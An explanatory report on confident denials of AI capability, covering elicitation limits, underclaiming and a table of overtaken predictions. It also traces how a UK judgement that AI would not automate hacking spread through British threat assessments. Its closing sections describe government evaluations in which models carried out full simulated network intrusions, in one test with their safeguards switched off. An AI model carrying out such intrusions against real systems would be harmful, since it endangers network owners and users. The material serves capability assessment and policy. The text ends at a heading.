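# Costs of confident capability denial in AI policy and risk assessment

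## What is a confident capability denial, and when is one overtaken?

A capability denial is a statement that artificial intelligence (AI) systems cannot do a given task, whether now, by a given date or ever. For example, in March 2025 a committee of the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, private institutions that advise the American government, found that no available AI tool could design a novel virus. Fuller (2025) summarized the finding for the Academies in *AI Tools Can Enhance U.S. Biosecurity*. In September 2025, Samuel King and colleagues reported in *Generative design of novel bacteriophages with genome language models* that they had used AI to design working viruses that infect bacteria. Whether this result contradicts the committee's finding depends on exactly what the committee denied.

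A capability denial is confident when an authority makes it with more certainty than the evidence allows. The opposite error is a false alarm, a claim that AI can do something, or soon will, that turns out to be wrong. Either error can hurt officials. Until roughly a decade ago, the risk of a wrong denial was small, because people could easily name everyday tasks, such as recognising an object in a photograph, that no AI system could do year after year. Karnofsky (2025) argued in *AI Has Been Surprising for Years* that AI no longer has such stable, well-understood limits, and that policymakers therefore face risks that nobody can observe yet but could arrive soon.

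### Four claims that sound alike

"AI can't do that" can mean that no one has shown an AI system doing the task. The evidence for this claim is a search for demonstrations, and its strength depends on where someone looked, up to what date, and whether a company or government might hold unpublished results. A single good demonstration refutes the claim. If the search finds none, current systems may still be able to do the task, since perhaps nobody has tried it.

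The claim that current systems cannot do the task requires that someone has tried, using the most capable systems of the day and making a real effort to get them to succeed. It also helps to know what the systems lack. The Academies' committee gave such a reason, which Fuller reported alongside the finding on viruses, when it said that no biological datasets suitable for training such a tool "are known to exist". This is again a claim about the record, used to support a claim about ability.

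A statement that AI will not do the task by some date is a forecast. Today's test results are evidence for or against it only as part of a trend, so it needs an estimate of how fast systems are improving, some account of what might hold them back, and a probability. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre made a forecast like this in *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, published in May 2025, which judged the development of fully automated, end-to-end advanced cyber attacks "unlikely to 2027".

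Finally, someone may mean that no system of this kind could ever do the task. Establishing that takes an argument that every such system lacks something the task requires, and the argument has to define both the kind of system and the task. Failed tests are not enough, however many there are. Such arguments exist, but people tend to cite them later for more than they establish.

### Why a failed test sets only a lower bound

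A capability evaluation tests what an AI system can do under stated conditions. These conditions include the elicitation, meaning the prompts, tools, computing budget and further training that testers use to bring out a model's best performance. A model's capability is the best result that any elicitation would produce, but a test uses only one or a few, so its score is a lower bound. Success shows that the model can do the task, barring luck or answers leaked into its training data, but failure shows only that the model did not do it under that set-up.

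A hypothetical model fails to repair a fault in a computer program when it must answer in a single reply without running the program. Testers then give it tools to run the code and read the error messages, and each attempt now has a 2 per cent chance of success. The chance of at least one success in *k* independent attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*, where *p* is the chance per attempt. This gives 18 per cent for ten attempts and 99.4 per cent for 250, provided that an automatic check can pick out the repair that works. A tester who stopped after the first reply could have written "the model cannot repair this fault" in good faith, even though the model itself did not change between the tests.

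By the same arithmetic, a short run of failures proves little. Ten failures in ten independent attempts are compatible, at the 95 per cent confidence level, with a true success rate as high as 26 per cent. After 250 straight failures, the upper limit falls to about 1.2 per cent.

Something close to this happened in an experiment reported in *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown and colleagues, 2024). DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, a large language model (an AI system trained on very large amounts of text to produce and act on language), tried to fix the 300 software faults in a benchmark called SWE-bench Lite. It solved 15.9 per cent of them with one attempt each and 56 per cent with 250. The best single-attempt result by any system at the time was 43 per cent, so a model that looked weak overtook the leader through repetition alone. The model had tools in both conditions. According to *More Bang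 for the Buck* (2026), a reanalysis of the same runs, each attempt was a full run of a coding agent that took about ten steps, such as searching and editing the code.

If the model had had the same 15.9 per cent chance of solving every fault on each attempt, 250 attempts would have solved practically all of them. Evidently it solved some faults often and others not once in 250 tries. Those remaining failures are much better evidence of inability than the original ones, though still only for that model inside that agent. The result also depends on the benchmark's tests, which recognise a correct repair. Where no such check existed, Brown and colleagues found that the common methods of choosing among many answers stopped improving after several hundred samples, so people cannot yet rely on a model just because one of its many answers is right.

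Computing budget matters in the same way as the number of attempts. Testers usually measure it in tokens, the fragments of text a model reads and writes. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has a practice network called The Last Ones, which it estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours to break through. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reported that no model finished it on a budget below 30 million tokens. AISI's earlier *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, from March 2026, reported that models solved about 8 per cent of a wider set of hacking tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. A run at the higher limit cost around $10 on average, so an attacker could easily afford a larger budget than many standard tests allow.

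More computing does not always improve a model's score, so a negative result cannot always be blamed on testers not trying hard enough. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, ran six frontier models, meaning the most capable general-purpose models of their time, on five benchmarks with budgets far above the usual size. On difficult mathematics problems, going from 1 million to 10 million tokens added 11.7 percentage points on average, with wide differences between models. On a set of medical conversations, a budget several hundred times the usual size added 0.3 points on the benchmark's own scale. AISI treats a score that is still rising when the test stops as a lower bound. A score that has levelled off is reasonable evidence that a current system cannot do better, although McFadyen and colleagues cautioned that other tools or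 another way of using the budget might still raise it.

Even a well-supported limit may hold for one model and not its successors. On The Last Ones, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, stopped improving well short of the end. McFadyen and colleagues thought it had probably reached the limit of its ability. A version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026, became the first model to complete both of AISI's practice networks.

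### Underclaiming

*The Dangers of Underclaiming* (Bowman, 2022) gave the name "underclaiming" to the habit of describing AI systems as less capable than the evidence shows. Samuel Bowman, then at New York University, was writing for fellow researchers on language processing. He thought they had gone too far in resisting hype and were losing credibility they would need when warning about real harms.

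Bowman's leading example is a 2017 experiment by Robin Jia and Percy Liang, who altered reading-comprehension passages in a way that fooled AI systems but not people. The best system scored 81 out of 100 on the ordinary passages and 39 on the harder of two altered sets. By 2019 a newer model scored 69 on that set, making half as many errors. Bowman found prominent papers from 2020 that still cited the 2017 failure as a fact about current systems, without mentioning which model had failed. He also drew ten papers at random from those that analysed language models at a large 2021 conference. None examined a model newer than summer 2019, and five examined only BERT, which dates from 2018. The median lag between a model's release and the paper was nearly three years. On one test of common-sense reasoning, BERT did slightly worse than chance while a later model of similar design reached 96 per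 cent, so the choice of model could reverse a paper's conclusion.

Ten papers is a small sample, and Bowman picked his other cases to make his point. But he gave a plausible reason why reports of failure in particular become outdated. Researchers repeat a success on each new generation of models because they want to show progress, and few have a motive to repeat a failure.

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in 2020 that training on text alone "cannot in principle" lead a system to learn meaning. Bowman accepted the argument under some definitions of meaning, but noted that it does not predict how well a system performs tasks carried out entirely in text. He also found that other researchers had cited it as if it showed a flaw in the performance of particular models.

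As a remedy, he proposed that anyone reporting a model's failure should state what kind of model it was, whether it is significantly less capable than the best available, and whether the testers built the evaluation to trick that model or one like it. The last item matters because some test sets consist only of questions that a chosen model got wrong, so that model scores zero on them whatever its ability.

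*Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) has since measured the lag on a far larger scale, and it seems to be growing. The study used a language model to sort 18,574 papers that tested AI on applied tasks in fields such as medicine and law. On an index that combines many benchmarks, the best model tested in the median paper scored 10.45 points below the best model available at the time. That is about a third larger than the gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released nine months apart in 2025. The gap between tested and available models widened by about 4 points a year.

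The exact size of the gap is uncertain because most papers give no test date, so Gringras and Salahshoor had to assume one. Among the 746 usable papers that gave a test date, the median gap was 3.52 points. For a policymaker who reads only summaries, the finding about wording is more troubling, because 52.5 per cent of abstracts stated their conclusions about "AI" in general rather than the models tested. Nobody reran the tests on newer models, so these findings don't prove the conclusions wrong, as Gringras and Salahshoor acknowledge.

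### Putting a number on "unlikely"

Denials about the future often reach officials in words of probability. British intelligence analysts use a fixed scale for these, the probability yardstick, which the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment maintains. The UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) sets out its seven bands:

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
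| Remote chance | above 0% to about 5% |
| Highly unlikely | about 10% to 20% |
| Unlikely | about 25% to 35% |
| Realistic possibility | about 40% to just under 50% |
| Likely or probable | about 55% to 75% |
| Highly likely | about 80% to 90% |
| Almost certain | about 95% to just under 100% |

The bands have gaps between them, which suits judgements that seldom rest on quantitative data. Analysts separately rate their confidence as high, moderate or low, according to how well supported the judgement is and how easily it might change. An analyst can judge with low confidence that something is highly unlikely, and for a fast-moving technology that may often be the honest position.

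The NCSC judged fully automated advanced attacks "unlikely to 2027", which by the table means a chance of roughly one in four to one in three that they would arrive in that period. That is a much weaker denial than "will not happen", and a government that took it as a reason not to prepare would have misread it.

### When a denial counts as overtaken

A denial is overtaken when a system of the type it covered does the task it ruled out, within the period it covered. Each part of this test can be hard to apply.

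A denial is overtaken only when AI does the same task the denial was about. By 2015 an AI system had beaten a careful human annotator at labelling images in a well-known competition. But Karnofsky pointed out that the images were well lit and had an obvious subject, so the result did not settle whether AI could match human sight in general. The virus case depends on whether the viruses were novel. In *Did AI synthesize novel viruses?*, eukaryote (2026), a pseudonymous blogger with some academic background in bacterial viruses, compared the 2025 work to training a language model on many copies of a famous poem, prompting it with the opening line and calling the result poetry. On that view, the viruses AI had designed were not novel.

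The wording of a denial determines which systems can overtake it. If someone denied that AI in general has an ability, any AI system that shows the ability overtakes the denial. Bender and Koller limited their claim to systems trained only on text, so success by a model that also learned from images would not overtake it. If a denial was about doing a task unaided, a model that needs an expert to steer every step does not overtake it.

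A forecast that denies a capability covers the period its author gave, and it is overtaken if the capability appears within that period. That alone does not show that the forecaster made an error, since events given a 30 per cent chance should happen about three times in ten. A present-tense denial covers only the systems that existed when someone made it, so a later model's success does not make the original claim false. But anyone who repeats the denial later is making a new claim about the present, and that claim can be overtaken even if the original was sound.

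Each case gets one of three verdicts. The denial is *overtaken* if a system has done the task in the setting the denial was about. It is *overtaken only in tests* if a system has succeeded in an evaluation or exercise, but nobody has documented a success in that setting. For example, a model that breaks into a practice network has carried out the steps of an attack, but not against a real target. Otherwise the denial is *still standing*, which may mean that serious attempts have failed, nobody has made one, or the period has not yet run out.

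## Which claims about the limits of language models failed, and how quickly?

In January 2022 Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner and then chief AI scientist at Meta, said on the Lex Fridman podcast that no text explains that when you push a table, an object on it moves too. He concluded that a model trained on text, even a future "GPT 5000", was "never gonna learn about this".

LeCun's denial was easier to check than most because it named both a task and a kind of system. OpenAI released GPT-4 fourteen months later, and Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that GPT-4 "obviously does it with ease". But he gave no test to support this, and he described LeCun's claim as one about physical reasoning in general, which is much broader than the question about the table. Even a correct answer to that exact question would be weak evidence, because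 the podcast had put the explanation into words and a later model could have been trained on a transcript.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, had published questions that the early language model GPT-2 got wrong. In *My Bet*, the blogger Scott Alexander put the same questions to a later version of GPT-3. He followed each with a similar question of his own, in case OpenAI had trained the model on the published examples. According to Aschenbrenner, GPT-3 solved the problems Marcus had found in GPT-2, and GPT-4 solved those he had found in GPT-3.

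Marcus's own test results were more mixed than his headlines suggested. In August 2020 he and Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, wrote in the subtitle of an article that GPT-3 "has no idea what it's talking about". *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3* (Davis and Marcus, 2022) reports 71 successes, 70 failures and 16 flawed answers in the tests behind that article.

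LeCun returned to the same podcast in March 2024, a year after GPT-4 came out. According to the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, he said that language models could not understand the physical world, remember, reason or plan, or could do so only "in a very primitive way". This is harder to test than his 2022 claim, since he could call any success primitive. He gave some concrete examples, such as learning to drive in 20 hours like a teenager, but these test how quickly a machine learns a physical skill. A text model could answer every question about tables and still fail those tests.

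LeCun doubted that models could learn physics from text because he thought text contained too little data. He estimated that a large model's training text came to about 2 × 10¹³ bytes, while a four-year-old has taken in about 10¹⁵ bytes through the eyes, some fifty times as much. If he is right, learning physics from text should be hard. But the estimate can't be used to predict which facts a text model will miss, so his example of the table was a guess.

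### Trick questions and an economics exam

In June 2022, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter argued against GPT-3 in an *Economist* article, *Artificial neural networks today are not conscious, according to Douglas Hofstadter*. He and a colleague, David Bender, had asked it nonsensical questions. GPT-3 gave the world record for walking across the English Channel as 18 hours and 33 minutes, and gave a date on which the Golden Gate Bridge had crossed Egypt for the second time. Hofstadter called these answers "cluelessly clueless" because he thought GPT-3 was unaware of its own ignorance.

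Within days, a blogger called rictic published *Contra Hofstadter on GPT-3 Nonsense*, which used a prompt telling GPT-3 to answer real questions and reply "yo be real" to nonsense. With this prompt, rictic reported, GPT-3 could often tell the two apart. Davis (2022) suspected that GPT-3 was instead separating ordinary questions from unusual ones, and would also dismiss sensible questions on unfamiliar subjects. If so, the prompt had not given GPT-3 the self-knowledge that Hofstadter found missing. But it did show that some of the nonsense came from the way Hofstadter and Bender had asked their questions, which their readers could not have known.

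Hofstadter allowed that systems combining language with sight, hearing and action might one day recognise absurd questions. He thought machine consciousness was at least decades away, but asked readers not to hold him to it because the world was changing faster than he had expected. In 2023 he changed his mind and told an interviewer that some of his core beliefs were collapsing.

In January 2023, Bryan Caplan, an economist at George Mason University, gave ChatGPT his latest midterm exam in labour economics and awarded it 31 points out of 100, a D. Matthew Barnett, who researched AI trends at the research organisation Epoch AI, quoted Caplan's post about the result in *GPT-4 takes Bryan Caplan's midterm and gets an A*. Caplan bet Barnett $500 that no AI would get an A on at least five of his six most recent midterms by 30 January 2029. In *AI Bet!*, he reasoned that at least 95 per cent of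 new technologies grossly overpromise and underdeliver. They agreed that the AI would have one attempt at each exam, that an A-minus would count, and that another economist would settle any dispute over the exams or the grading.

GPT-4 took the same midterm about two months later and scored 73, which was an A on Caplan's scale and would have ranked fourth in his class. It got full marks for explaining other economists' arguments, but only 3 out of 10 on a question about licensing car mechanics, where Caplan thought it had failed to apply basic supply and demand. Caplan wrote in *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A* that he would have expected a C that year and a B in three years, and that "Base rates have clearly failed me."

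Caplan first suspected that GPT-4 had seen his blog post about the exam. He then tested GPT-4 on an exam for a new course, which had no earlier exams, and it got the highest score in the class (Caplan, 2023, *GPT-4 Takes a New Midterm and Gets an A*). GPT-4 now had two of the five A's the bet required, so Aschenbrenner was premature in writing that Caplan had lost. Caplan had declined to concede after the first A, though he gave himself only a 10 to 15 per cent chance of winning by luck.

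### ARC-AGI

Some researchers thought they had found a more lasting limit in ARC-AGI, a reasoning test that the AI researcher François Chollet created in 2019. Each problem shows a few pairs of coloured grids. In a simple example, the first grid of each pair might contain closed outlines, and the second the same outlines filled with yellow. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Because every problem has its own rule, memorising old answers does not help much.

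On the ARC-AGI benchmark, GPT-3 scored zero in 2020 and GPT-4o scored 5 per cent in 2024, although much simpler programs that tried large numbers of possible rules had reached up to 50 per cent. On 20 December 2024, ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reported that OpenAI's new model, o3, had scored 75.7 per cent on 100 private problems, and 87.5 per cent with about 172 times as much computing.

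These results came with qualifications. OpenAI had trained o3 on three quarters of the public practice problems, and ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, had not been able to test a version without that training. The cheaper runs cost about $26 a problem and the expensive ones thousands of dollars a problem, compared with about $5 for a person. Even in the expensive runs, o3 failed about 9 per cent of a public set of problems, including some that people find easy.

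Chollet thought o3 worked differently from earlier models. In his view, a model like GPT-4 retrieves patterns it has memorised and cannot combine them into a new method, so more computing power would not have helped it. He speculated that o3 searches through many lines of reasoning before it answers. If he was right, his denial about the older models still holds. But an official who had read that language models cannot adapt to new problems would have had no warning that the next kind could.

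Ninety-six experts wrote the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), with an advisory panel nominated by 30 countries, the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD. They finished writing on 5 December 2024, fifteen days before the o3 announcement. Before the report was published in January, its chair, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, added a note saying that o3 had achieved a breakthrough on a test that "many experts, including myself, thought was out of reach until recently".

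Bengio asked policymakers to read the risk assessments knowing that AI had gained capabilities since the experts wrote them. He added that nobody outside OpenAI yet had information about o3's real-world capabilities. He did not say when he and the other experts had formed their view, so nobody can work out how long it lasted.

ARC Prize has replaced the test twice. When it launched the first replacement, ARC-AGI-2, in March 2025, language models without extra reasoning scored zero and reasoning systems scored in single digits. At least two people had solved each problem within two attempts (ARC Prize, 2025). That year 1,455 teams entered a competition to beat the test, and the best scored 24 per cent (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, *ARC Prize 2025*, 2026). By June 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had scored 89.2 per cent, and in November OpenAI's GPT-6.2 scored 95.8 per cent (ARC Prize, *Results*).

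ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small turn-based games that come without instructions. In one, the player has to discover how to get through a maze with guards and moving patrols. When the test was released on 25 March 2026, people could solve all of the games and frontier models scored 0.26 per cent (ARC Prize, 2026). Claude Opus 5 reached 30 per cent in late July, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9 per cent in September, a little over five months after the release.

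That last score depended heavily on the software around the model. In ARC Prize's standard set-up, GPT-6 Astra could carry forward only the notes it wrote for itself, and its best score was 62.7 per cent. It reached 99.9 per cent with OpenAI's tools, which preserved its hidden reasoning from one step to the next and condensed long conversations. On its "low" reasoning setting, the model scored 17.5 per cent in the standard set-up and 98 per cent with OpenAI's tools.

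ARC Prize had also predicted that even when an AI solved a game, it would need many more moves than a person, because it would have to explore more. For a human baseline, the foundation had about 500 members of the public play the games and took the median number of moves among those who finished each level. GPT-6 Astra used fewer moves than this median on 96 per cent of levels. ARC Prize reported the failed prediction in the same article as the result, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

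The foundation does not regard GPT-6 Astra as human-level AI, and it had warned at the launch that a top score would not prove that a model had reached that level. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most real work. Many other models still fail the games. Inkling 2 Small, which Thinking Machines released in November 2026, scored 2.55 per cent.

### Mathematics

In 2021 researchers released MATH, a set of problems from high-school mathematics competitions, on which GPT-3 scored about 5 per cent. The researchers wrote that simply making models larger would be "impractical for achieving strong mathematical reasoning if scaling trends continue". By mid-2022 the best score was 50 per cent, achieved by Google's Minerva. Aschenbrenner uses this as an example of a failed denial, but the researchers had said only that size alone would not be enough. They may well have been right,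 since Minerva reached that score by answering each problem 64 times and taking the most common answer. Even so, the claim was of little use for predicting what would happen next.

Epoch AI tried to make a test that would last longer with FrontierMath, released in November 2024. Professional mathematicians wrote the problems, and each has a definite answer, usually a number, that a computer can check. A typical problem might ask how many solutions an equation has in a very large but finite number system. The answer can be more than ten digits long, so a model cannot get it by guessing.

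When the FrontierMath benchmark was released in November 2024, the best models solved about 2 per cent of its problems. The mathematician Terence Tao, who had looked at some of the hardest, expected AI to be unable to solve them for at least several years. In December 2024, OpenAI announced a score of about 25 per cent for o3. It released a different version of o3 in April 2025, which scored about 10 per cent when Epoch AI tested it.

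Epoch AI later added a harder set of problems, Tier 4, to FrontierMath. In 2025, GPT-5 Pro solved 13 per cent of them in one run, and 17 per cent in at least one of two runs. OpenAI had paid for FrontierMath and had access to 28 of the 48 Tier 4 problems, with their solutions. But Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reported that five of the eight problems GPT-5 Pro solved were among the 20 that OpenAI could not see, so access does not explain the result. In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported a score of 98 per cent on Tier 4, which leaves about one problem unsolved.

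Errors in the test caused some of the earlier failures. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records corrections to several problems, including a public one that several models had answered correctly as printed. Epoch AI released a revised version in June 2026 with 338 problems, 43 of them in Tier 4, according to systems-analysis.ru. Epoch AI also keeps a separate collection of problems that no mathematician has solved.

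Unsolved problems matter here because many people who accepted that AI could pass tests doubted that it could discover anything. In December 2023, Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist then working at OpenAI, described this view in *On being wrong about AI*. He wrote that many of his academic colleagues were confident that language models would "never touch the highest reaches of human creativity", where people produce fundamentally new ideas. He did not know whether they were right.

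In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that the mathematician Paul Erdős had made in 1946. The question is how many pairs of points can lie exactly one unit apart when you place a given number of points on a flat surface, and Erdős had proposed a limit on how fast that number can grow. Nine outside mathematicians verified the disproof, as The Decoder (May 2026) reported in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...*

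On 6 October OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by another unreleased model, with solutions to or progress on 372 problems. It withdrew three the next day because of a sign error, Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...* (October 2026). About 45 per cent of the papers came with computer-checkable proofs, according to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (November 2026).

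Zvi Mowshowitz (October 2026) added in *New Math from OpenAI* that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt. The model therefore made progress on roughly 9 per cent of them, so a short run of failures would again have proved little.

On the same day, OpenAI released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a well-known problem about which computing tasks are hard to solve even approximately. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, October 2026) reports that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the problem for years, said the proof contains a completely new construction. This is the kind of evidence Aaronson's colleagues would have needed, but they never said which discovery would count, so they could still reply that the highest reaches of creativity lie elsewhere.

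### How the wording affected the outcome

The table gives the time from each claim to the most directly relevant result. It includes only denials that later evidence challenged, so it cannot be used to estimate how often denials fail in general.

| Who and when | Claim | Result | Time between | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeCun, January 2022 | A model trained on text will never learn that an object moves with the table under it | GPT-4, March 2023, according to Aschenbrenner | 14 months | Overtaken, though Aschenbrenner showed no test |
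| Hofstadter, June 2022 | GPT-3 has no idea when a question is nonsense | GPT-3 with a new prompt, June 2022 | Days | Overtaken only in tests, and Davis disputed the result |
| Caplan, January 2023 | No AI will get an A on five of six midterms by January 2029 | GPT-4 had two A's by April 2023 | About 2 months to the first A | Still standing on its terms in April 2023 |
| Colleagues of Aaronson, reported December 2023 | Language models will never reach the highest creativity | Disproof of Erdős's conjecture, May 2026 | 29 months | Overtaken if a new result on a famous problem counts |
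| Tao, November 2024 | The hardest FrontierMath problems will resist AI for several years | GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on Tier 4, September 2026 | 22 months | Overtaken |
| Bengio and other experts, date unknown | ARC-AGI is out of reach | o3, December 2024 | Unknown | Overtaken |
| ARC Prize, before March 2026 | AI will need more moves than people to solve new games | GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | At least 5 months | Overtaken |

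Caplan and ARC Prize wrote the most useful denials, because they decided in advance what would prove them wrong. Both later said the results surprised them. Caplan's bet also allowed for an unfair exam. LeCun's 2022 example was nearly as clear, but he and his critics never agreed on a test, and by 2024 he was making a broader claim that was harder to refute. The view Aaronson described came with no test.

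The delay between training a model and releasing it probably makes AI progress look more sudden than it was. OpenAI finished training GPT-4, the model that surprised Caplan, in August 2022, five months before he made his bet. It already existed when he wrote that AI enthusiasm looked like "mass hysteria", but he was judging AI by the best model he could use. The models behind the mathematics results of May and October 2026 were also unreleased when OpenAI announced the results. An official who judges what AI can do only by public products may be several months behind the companies that build it.

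## How did a limit on AI hacking enter British threat assessments?

In October 2023, a week before it hosted an international summit on AI safety, the British government published *Safety and security risks of generative artificial intelligence to 2025 (Annex B)*. In it, the government judged that generative AI (systems that create text, images and other content) was "unlikely to fully automate computer hacking by 2025". Over the next year and a half, a House of Lords committee repeated this judgement, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, made two similar ones.

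The probability yardstick printed with the paper defines "unlikely" as a 25 to 35 per cent chance. Officials chose this rating because, although AI could already help attackers tailor scam emails, experiments in finding software flaws and evading detection were "significantly less mature". They acknowledged that the forecast could be wrong, since progress since 2020 had "greatly outpaced expert expectations" and governments would very probably lack a full view of what private companies were developing. They looked no further than 2025 because the field was moving fast and experts could not agree on how to measure it.

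The wording was ambiguous. Automating "computer hacking" could mean taking over one neglected computer or breaking into a bank, and "by 2025" could mean by the start or the end of that year.

### The first NCSC assessment

The next judgement, in the NCSC's *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat* (24 January 2024), was that more advanced uses of AI in cyber operations were "unlikely to be realised before 2025". The report said that in the near term, finding flaws, writing malicious software and moving between machines inside a network would "continue to rely on human expertise". AI would therefore mainly help attackers who were already capable.

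The analysts also graded how much they expected AI to improve attackers' performance on each task over two years, compared with existing tools. For moving through a network, they expected minimal uplift for states and organised criminals and none for novices.

British analysts saw data as the main obstacle. They thought an AI system could learn to write malware that gets past security filters only if someone trained it on good examples of attack code, and that there was a realistic possibility that highly capable states had enough of them. They also allowed that such obstacles might matter less as better models spread. This proved more useful than the point about data, because the model that completed a full practice attack in 2026 was a general-purpose commercial model that no attacker had to build.

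The NCSC based the whole assessment on the assumption of no significant breakthrough in transformative AI during the period. It sensibly asked readers to keep this assumption under review, but defined transformative AI only as advanced AI with a "transformative impact on society". A security manager could not have used that definition to decide when the assessment no longer applied.

### Footnote 223

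Nine days later, the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee repeated the government's October judgement in *Large language models and generative AI* (2024). The committee was describing how future models might become destructive cyber tools, perhaps inside systems that could improve and copy themselves. In footnote 223, it added that the government thought generative AI was unlikely to fully automate hacking by 2025.

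The committee copied the judgement accurately and kept the word "unlikely". In the main text it wrote that such tools did not seem to exist yet, but that sudden leaps in capability "cannot be ruled out". The committee concluded that catastrophic risks were not likely within three years, by early 2027, but the government had looked only to 2025, so the footnote covered at most two of those three years. The footnote also left out the government's reasons and its warning about technological surprise, which readers needed to judge how long the forecast might last.

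### The second NCSC assessment

The NCSC returned to the question on 7 May 2025, when Pat McFadden, a Cabinet minister, presented its new paper at the agency's CYBERUK conference as a declassified intelligence assessment. According to Tech Monitor, his message was that AI would make attacks more frequent and more intense. That message did not include the limit on automation, and neither do the key judgements at the front of the paper.

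The limit appears in the body of the assessment, as a forecast that fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks are "unlikely to 2027". The next sentence is "Skilled cyber actors will need to remain in the loop."

These two sentences do not agree. "Unlikely" leaves roughly a one-in-three chance that someone would develop such attacks in the period. If anyone did, skilled people would no longer have to be in the loop, so the chance that attackers would still need them was at most 65 to 75 per cent, which is "likely" on the yardstick. But "will need to" expresses certainty. The analysts could have fixed this by writing that skilled actors "will likely need to" remain.

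They may have meant the sentence only to explain the forecast before it. But a hurried reader could easily have taken it as a fact to plan around, because it has no date and makes sense without a table of probabilities.

To their credit, the same analysts wrote that "Technical surprise is likely". On their scale, "likely" means a 55 to 75 per cent chance, about twice the chance they gave fully automated attacks. But they did not connect the warning to any particular judgement, so readers had to guess which judgements a surprise might overturn.

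An official who read "unlikely" in both forecasts might also not have noticed that together they allowed about an even chance of fully automated hacking by 2027. Suppose that the chance was 30 per cent up to 2025 and, if such hacking had not arrived by then, another 30 per cent up to 2027. The chance over the whole period is then 1 − 0.7², or 51 per cent. This is only a rough guide, because the government wrote about hacking in general in 2023 and the NCSC wrote about "advanced" attacks in 2025.

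### Tests on practice networks

The NCSC's forecast was reasonable on the evidence of the time. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the hacking tasks that AI could complete unaided in early 2023 would take a human expert less than ten minutes. By mid-2025, AI could complete tasks that would take an expert over an hour. The institute estimated that this task length was doubling every eight months or faster. If it doubled every eight months from one hour in mid-2025, it would reach 20 hours in the spring of 2028.

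The Last Ones simulates an attack on a company's network. The attack has 32 steps, from a first look around to control of the whole network, and AISI estimates that it would take a human expert 20 hours. In April 2026, AISI gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview access to the network and told it to attack. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

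This happened roughly two years earlier than the eight-month trend implied. The comparison is rough, since the trend is based on tasks that models complete half the time. Still, AISI probably understated what Mythos Preview could do, because each attempt was limited to 100 million tokens and the model was still making progress when it reached that limit.

At a success rate of 3 in 10, an attacker who made ten independent attempts would have a 97 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. On a real network the attempts would not be independent, because an early failure might alert its defenders.

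Mythos Preview failed on AISI's other practice network, Cooling Tower, which simulates an industrial control system. AISI cautioned that this did not necessarily mean the model was bad at attacking industrial equipment, because it had got stuck among the ordinary office computers.

That caution was justified. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that a later version of Mythos Preview completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts and The Last Ones in 6 of 10. With so few attempts, the rise from 3 to 6 on The Last Ones could easily be chance. The Cooling Tower result is more informative because no model had completed that industrial network before.

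AISI had already shortened its estimate of the doubling time to 4.7 months in February 2026. At that rate, AI would have reached 20-hour tasks in early 2027. According to The Decoder, AISI found that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had "substantially exceeded" even the faster trend, but could not tell whether this was a lasting change or a single jump.

All of these attacks took place on networks with no security staff defending them, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could at least attack small, weakly defended company networks once someone had given it access, but could not say how the model would do against well-defended ones.

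Ten experts at the security firm XBOW also tested Mythos Preview. The model was excellent at finding flaws, especially when it could read a program's source code, but XBOW rated it only fair or mediocre on some tasks that required judgement, according to The Decoder. This gives some support to the NCSC's view that attackers would still need skilled people, at least to decide what to do with the flaws a model finds.

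AISI then built a harder network, called Zero Energy, with help from the NCSC. It represents a research company that follows many of the recommended security practices. Unlike the earlier networks, it has no flaws planted by AISI for the models to find. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*, from December 2026, gives the results for three models released between July and November. AISI switched off the safeguards that normally stop the models from helping with attacks.

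AISI spent five months building the network, and models solved it the first time AISI used it. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, but GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all eleven of the runs it finished, and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest success took 5 hours and 18 minutes, and its median cost was $168. An official who had tested only GPT-5.6 Sol would have had good reason to deny that models could solve the network, but would have been wrong within months.

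Zero Energy had no defenders either, and it was smaller than most company networks. A set-up error also gave the models more internal access at the start than AISI had intended, though it gave them no passwords. According to KBY Technologies, AISI said the results do not show whether a model could avoid detection or cause harm on a live network.

### Attacks on real targets

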